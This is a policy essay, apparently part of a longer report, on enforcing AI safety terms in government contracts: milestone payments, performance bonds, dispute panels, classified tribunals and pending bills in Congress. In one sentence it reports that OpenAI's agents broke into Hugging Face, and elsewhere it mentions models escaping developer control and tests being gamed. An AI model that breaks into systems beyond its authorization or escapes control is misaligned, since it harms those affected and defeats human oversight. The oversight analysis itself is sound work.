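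Detailed terms can also drive away smaller companies. Lyskawa (2026), in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, reports a similar concern about the Pentagon's guidance on buying "unbiased" AI, whose broad language officials could apply unevenly. Fist and colleagues would largely avoid this problem by covering only frontier developers.

The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification programme, CMMC, shows that contract requirements can take many years to come into force. Tillipman traces the programme to a 2010 executive order and notes that industry pressure narrowed it and delayed it for years. The main contract clause took effect only in November 2025.

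An award can also make a breach easier to prove by changing who has to prove what. *The Most Important Phrase in GSA's Revised AI Clause Has No Definition* (Tillipman, 2026) describes the problem that vendors decide for themselves which records count as government data. The June draft of GSA's clause didn't require vendors to record those decisions, so a vendor might already have reused or deleted the data by the time anyone asked.

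Tillipman suggests borrowing from the rules on contractors' conflicts of interest. If the same staff or systems handled government data and worked on the vendor's commercial products, the government could infer that the vendor had misused the data. The vendor could answer with dated plans or proof that it kept the teams apart.

An agency could apply the same method to safety tests by stating in the award that a missing test log counts as a missed test unless the developer proves otherwise. This rule might punish a developer for an innocent filing error, so the award should also let the developer rerun the test on the same version of the model within a few weeks.

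### Paying for verified milestones

Under a milestone agreement, the agency pays a fixed sum each time the developer completes an agreed step. For a safety condition, the step might be a test that an outsider has checked. In the best-known government example, NASA signed agreements with SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler in 2006 to develop spacecraft that could carry cargo to the International Space Station.

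Rocketplane Kistler failed to raise the private money its milestones required. NASA ended the agreement in 2007 after paying about $32 million of a possible $207 million, and used most of the rest to fund another company. SpaceX reached the station in 2012, almost three years later than planned, and NASA had to add $118 million in new milestones. Paying by milestone limited NASA's loss on a failed partner but didn't prevent delays or extra costs.

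Milestones could greatly improve the developer's incentives in the earlier example of a $20 million award. Withholding the last $5 million didn't deter the developer from skipping $2 million of tests, because the agency detected only one breach in five. If an outsider has to verify the tests before the agency pays that $5 million, the developer gains from skipping them only if its chance of fooling the outsider is above 60 per cent.

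The Federation of American Scientists estimates that one evaluation costs roughly $0.7 million to $3.3 million, so a full evaluation at each of four milestones would cost between $2.8 million and $13.2 million. To spend less, the agency could have someone review the documents for the first three payments and pay for a full evaluation only before the last.

Paying for a test result also gives developers a reason to optimize for the test. The Federation of American Scientists memo describes a National Institute of Justice competition to predict which offenders would reoffend. Researchers argued that its scoring rewarded trivial solutions that exploited the metrics but wouldn't work in practice. An AI milestone would need secret test questions and some evidence from ordinary use.

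Small developers may object that they can't afford to wait for payment. Smaller, more frequent milestones would help, and the agency could pay for the tests in advance, since it wants the developer to run them regardless of the result.

### Performance bonds

A performance bond is a promise by a third company, called a surety, to pay the government or get the work finished if the contractor defaults. Congress has required bonds for most larger federal construction contracts since 1935. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) generally discourages them for other contracts but allows them when the government needs protection.

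For an AI award, the surety could pay a set amount if the developer released a model without the agreed tests. The developer in the earlier example needed to face a penalty of more than $10 million, so the agency might ask for a bond slightly above that. At 2 per cent, a fairly typical rate in construction, the bond would cost the developer about $200,000 a year. An AI bond would probably cost more, because sureties have decades of data on builders and very little on AI developers.

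A surety normally has the right to recover from the contractor whatever it pays out, so the developer would still bear the penalty. The bond mainly protects the agency if the developer runs out of money, which makes it useful for a start-up and nearly pointless for Google. The agency would also need a law authorizing a fixed penalty, as it had for the CHIPS Act clawback, because courts generally won't enforce a contractual sum meant to punish.

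An AI agency should insist on a surety, a bank guarantee or cash, because a company's own finances are a weak guarantee. American coal companies must guarantee that they will restore the land they mine, but some states let large companies rely on their own finances instead of a surety. Three of the biggest, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 while relying on such "self-bonds". If no surety will offer an AI company a bond at a reasonable price, the agency can hold back part of each payment until the final tests are complete.

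### Standing panels and binding experts

Large construction projects often have a dispute board, usually three engineers or lawyers. Its members join at the start, visit the site regularly and hear disagreements as they come up. Under the widely used international contracts published by FIDIC, the engineers' federation, the board normally has 84 days to decide. Both sides must obey the decision at once, even if one goes on to arbitration. American boards usually only make recommendations.

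The industry group that promotes these boards reports that nearly all the disputes they hear go no further. The group has an interest in saying so, and owners and builders who agree to a board may already get on better than most. Still, the boards have been used since the 1970s on projects where delay is very expensive, which suggests that the people paying for them find them worthwhile.

A panel for AI awards could consist of a model tester, a statistician and a procurement lawyer. They would read the test instructions before work began, and might notice that the instructions didn't specify how many attempts the model gets at each question. Finding independent members would be difficult, since nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, according to Hatheway. A panel would also be too expensive for a typical grant, but one panel could serve all of an agency's AI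 awards.

Binding expert determination is a narrower process in which the two sides ask an expert a specific question and agree to accept the answer. Companies often use it to settle disagreements about the accounts when one buys another. It is quick, and courts rarely reopen the result, but the parties can still argue about which questions the expert may decide.

In *Chicago Bridge & Iron v. Westinghouse* (2017), Westinghouse wanted an accounting expert to consider claims worth more than $2 billion. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the contract gave the expert a much narrower role. An award funding AI development should therefore state whether the expert only grades answers or also decides whether the developer has broken the agreement.

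American agencies can use non-binding panels freely, but they have less freedom to accept binding decisions. Under the Administrative Dispute Resolution Act, an agency must have its own guidance before it can use binding arbitration, and the arbitration agreement must cap the award. The agency also can't require a company to accept arbitration as a condition of getting a contract. A court might apply the same limits to an expert whose decisions are binding, so the agency should make using one optional.

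Mediation avoids these problems because neither side has to accept the result. Contract appeals boards already offer it with good results. But the next developer can't learn from a private settlement what a term such as "harmful response" means, so the same argument can come up again under another award.

### Disputes over classified work

Secrecy can prevent a court from deciding a case. In 1991 the Navy ended a contract for the A-12 stealth aircraft, claiming that General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas had defaulted. The companies replied that the government had withheld what it knew about stealth technology. The courts couldn't examine that defence without risking the disclosure of military secrets.

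In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that both sides had to stay where they were when the lawsuit began, so the government couldn't recover the $1.35 billion it sought and the companies couldn't collect the $1.2 billion they claimed. The parties settled in 2014, 23 years after the dispute started. An AI developer could face the same problem if the Pentagon said that a model had failed a classified test.

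Security-cleared judges and experts could help, but clearances alone wouldn't have been enough in the A-12 case, because the government's privilege kept the evidence out. Congress would have to let a tribunal use such evidence.

Britain has used a system like this since the 1990s, mostly in immigration and national security cases. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, represents a person's interests in closed hearings. After seeing the secret evidence, the advocate generally can't discuss it with that person. In an AI case, the advocate might not be able to ask the developer's engineers whether a test was fair. The tribunal would therefore need cleared AI experts, and should give the developer as full a summary of the evidence as possible.

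### A faster route through the courts

Under British construction law, either side can take a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally has 28 days to decide. The loser has to comply straight away but can still bring the whole case to court afterwards. A specialist court enforces adjudicators' decisions on a shortened timetable, so a company can't easily delay payment by refusing to cooperate.

Congress could create something similar by extending the contract boards' 180-day procedure to safety disputes above its current $100,000 limit. A judge would still need help with the science, and six months is little time to exchange evidence about how a model works. The procedure would suit a dispute over a few test answers better than one over a developer's entire training process.

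Anthropic has proposed a court procedure for AI emergencies rather than contract disputes. Under its draft bill, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The risk would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

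A failed hacking test on a government contract would rarely meet that standard. But the bill could affect contracts in another way, because it would bar every other agency from suspending a model's "development, deployment, or internal use", according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. An agency that stops using a model it has bought probably isn't suspending it in this sense. The bill should say so, because a vendor might otherwise try to use it to challenge a contract term such as GSA's right to suspend use.

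### A review body inside the company

*A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, posted on the Alignment Forum by a former Google DeepMind employee, proposes a review body within the developer to police the government's use of the company's AI for targeting and surveillance. The body would enforce usage restrictions rather than safety conditions, but parts of the proposal could also help with safety conditions.

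The body would have seven members, at least four of them from AI research. Two would come from teams that work on government projects and would step aside when their own deals came up. The body would review risky contracts before signature within ten business days, with a possible ten-day extension. It couldn't veto a contract, but if the chief scientist or chief executive overruled it, they would have to explain why in writing.

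The findings would stay private, but AI employees would receive a yearly report of how many times management had overruled the body. An employee working on a project could also ask about its status, and if management had overruled a finding of non-compliance, the company couldn't require anyone to keep working on that project. This could put real pressure on a company that struggles to hire researchers. To shut the body down, management would have to give employees 30 days' notice and disclose any unresolved findings.

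For classified work, two or three members with security clearances would examine the details and give their colleagues an unclassified summary. If their colleagues doubted the summary, they could ask another cleared person for a second opinion. A contract tribunal could use the same method.

An agency shouldn't rely on such a body to check a safety condition, because the chief scientist appoints and can remove its members, and the company controls whether outsiders see its findings. But the framework also requires a neutral auditor, acceptable to both sides, to verify compliance. An agency and a developer could agree on a similar auditor for safety tests, with both receiving the full results.

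### One failed test under four designs

These designs would handle the failed hacking test from the earlier example differently. The agency counted five harmful responses, two more than the contract allows, but the company says two of them were harmless. This time the company also argues that even a failed test isn't a breach, because the contract gives it time to fix the model and try again. The agency thinks the contract allows this only if the test itself had a technical fault.

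The dates below assume that the agency fails the model on 11 January 2027, as before, and that talks last two weeks. The panel then takes 84 days, as under a FIDIC contract. Choosing an expert takes two weeks, and the expert takes 30 days. The two formal routes start on 30 April, when the contracting officer denies the company's claim. The fast court then takes 180 days. The year for a cleared tribunal is a guess, because a judge may have to settle arguments about secrecy before considering the test.

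| | Standing panel | Binding expert | Cleared tribunal | Fast court track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 19 April 2027 | 10 March 2027 | About April 2028 | 27 October 2027, before any appeal |
| Technical competence | High, and members already know the test | High on the two answers, low on contract law | Depends on finding cleared AI experts | Judge relies on each side's experts |
| Independence | Both sides choose members, who may have industry ties | Both sides choose, with the same risk | Judges are independent, but the government controls clearances | Strongest |
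| Secrecy | Private, but members need clearances for classified work | Private, and the expert may need only the test answers | Can use secret evidence, but the company may see only a summary | Mostly public, with protection for trade secrets |
| The model meanwhile | Panel can suggest limited use | Agency decides | Tribunal could order limits if the law allows | Court could order limits if the law allows |
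| The $2 million meanwhile | Agency holds it, then follows the decision at once | Agency or a neutral account holds it | Agency holds it | Agency holds it |

The expert is the fastest option and might end the dispute. If both answers are harmless, the model has three failures and passes, so the company gets its money. If either is harmful, the model has at least four failures and does not pass, and someone else then has to decide whether the company gets another try. The panel could answer both questions by April because one of its members is a lawyer.

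The panel might also decide that either count is too close to the limit to settle the matter and recommend more trials. An expert whose only task is to grade two answers couldn't do that, so the contract should allow more testing when the result is close.

If the company released a new model every three months, it would release about one before the panel decided, about three before the fast court decided, and about ten before the present board process ended. None of the designs needs to require the agency to use the new model while it waits for a decision. The agency could keep using the previous version, or use the new one for work that doesn't involve security.

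For an unclassified contract of this size, the best arrangement is probably to have an expert do the grading and a panel decide everything else, after which the parties could still go to a board or court. A small grant could use a single expert and mediation. A security-cleared tribunal is worth the delay only when the parties can't separate the disputed facts from the secret ones.

### Whether contracts can carry this weight

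In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) argues that contracts are a poor substitute for public law, however well officials write them. A contract binds only the companies that sign it, and the public often can't read it. The two sides can also rewrite it without a public process. For example, OpenAI announced new surveillance terms for its Pentagon deal within days, after employees and users had protested. Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to settle questions about surveillance, targeting and intelligence oversight.

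Tillipman also thinks contract disputes come too late, because a ruling may arrive months or years after the government has used the system in the disputed way. The contractor may not be able to withdraw its product. She cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic tried to withdraw Claude, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until there was a replacement.

Much of this argument concerns usage restrictions, which a developer has to enforce against the government. The argument is weaker for safety conditions, because an agency that doubts a model can stop using it while the dispute continues. Her points about who signs a contract and who can read it apply to both.

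Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) argues that binding international treaties cover nuclear technology, aviation and pathogen research, but the most consequential decisions about military AI are made in contract negotiations.

Contracts can set rules faster than legislation. GSA wrote three versions of its AI clause in seven months, while Congress passed no general AI law. A purchasing rule can also change the products sold to everyone. Tillipman's example is section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Many vendors found it cheaper to make one accessible product than separate government and commercial versions. But section 508 is a statute that works through purchasing, so it supports combining legislation with contracts more than it supports using contracts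 alone.

The Federation of American Scientists calls procurement the "first line of defense" for responsible AI in government because it is how the technology enters government. It also warns that a poorly written contract can lock in weak accountability for years. Contracts are therefore easy to adapt only if the agency writes them to allow changes.

These proposals also need skilled people to carry them out. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on the Pentagon's AI strategy, warns that retirements, buyouts and job cuts are shrinking the workforce that would do this work. Even if Congress passed a testing law, there might be too few people who understand the tests. But a central regulator could hire one team of specialists instead of expecting every contracting office to find its own.

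An agency buying a model now can't wait for Congress and needs tests that suit its own work, but a duty that should apply to every powerful model belongs in a statute. If Congress passed one, agencies could cite its tests in their awards and argue less about what "adequate testing" means.

### Bills in Congress

Several bills would put safety duties on developers whether or not they take public money. The best known, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers of the most advanced models to follow a framework for managing risk. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, wanted the bill to include rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's competing draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA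 reported.

Some proposals would let the government stop a model:

- Senate negotiators drafted a bill in September that would give AI companies a duty of care, allow the government to block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- A House bill sponsored by Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026)).
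- Anthropic's published framework would let the government block or reverse a release after a failed test, whereas the evaluator in OpenAI's plan couldn't block one, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

A power to block a release would be much stronger than anything in an ordinary award, because the developer couldn't escape it by giving up government business. It would also make a fair and fast appeal more important, because a blocking order, unlike the loss of a contract, would stop the developer from selling its model to other customers.

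Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders in September for a vote on their AI bill. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models with some Republican support, but considers the scope and timing uncertain because President Trump can veto what they pass.
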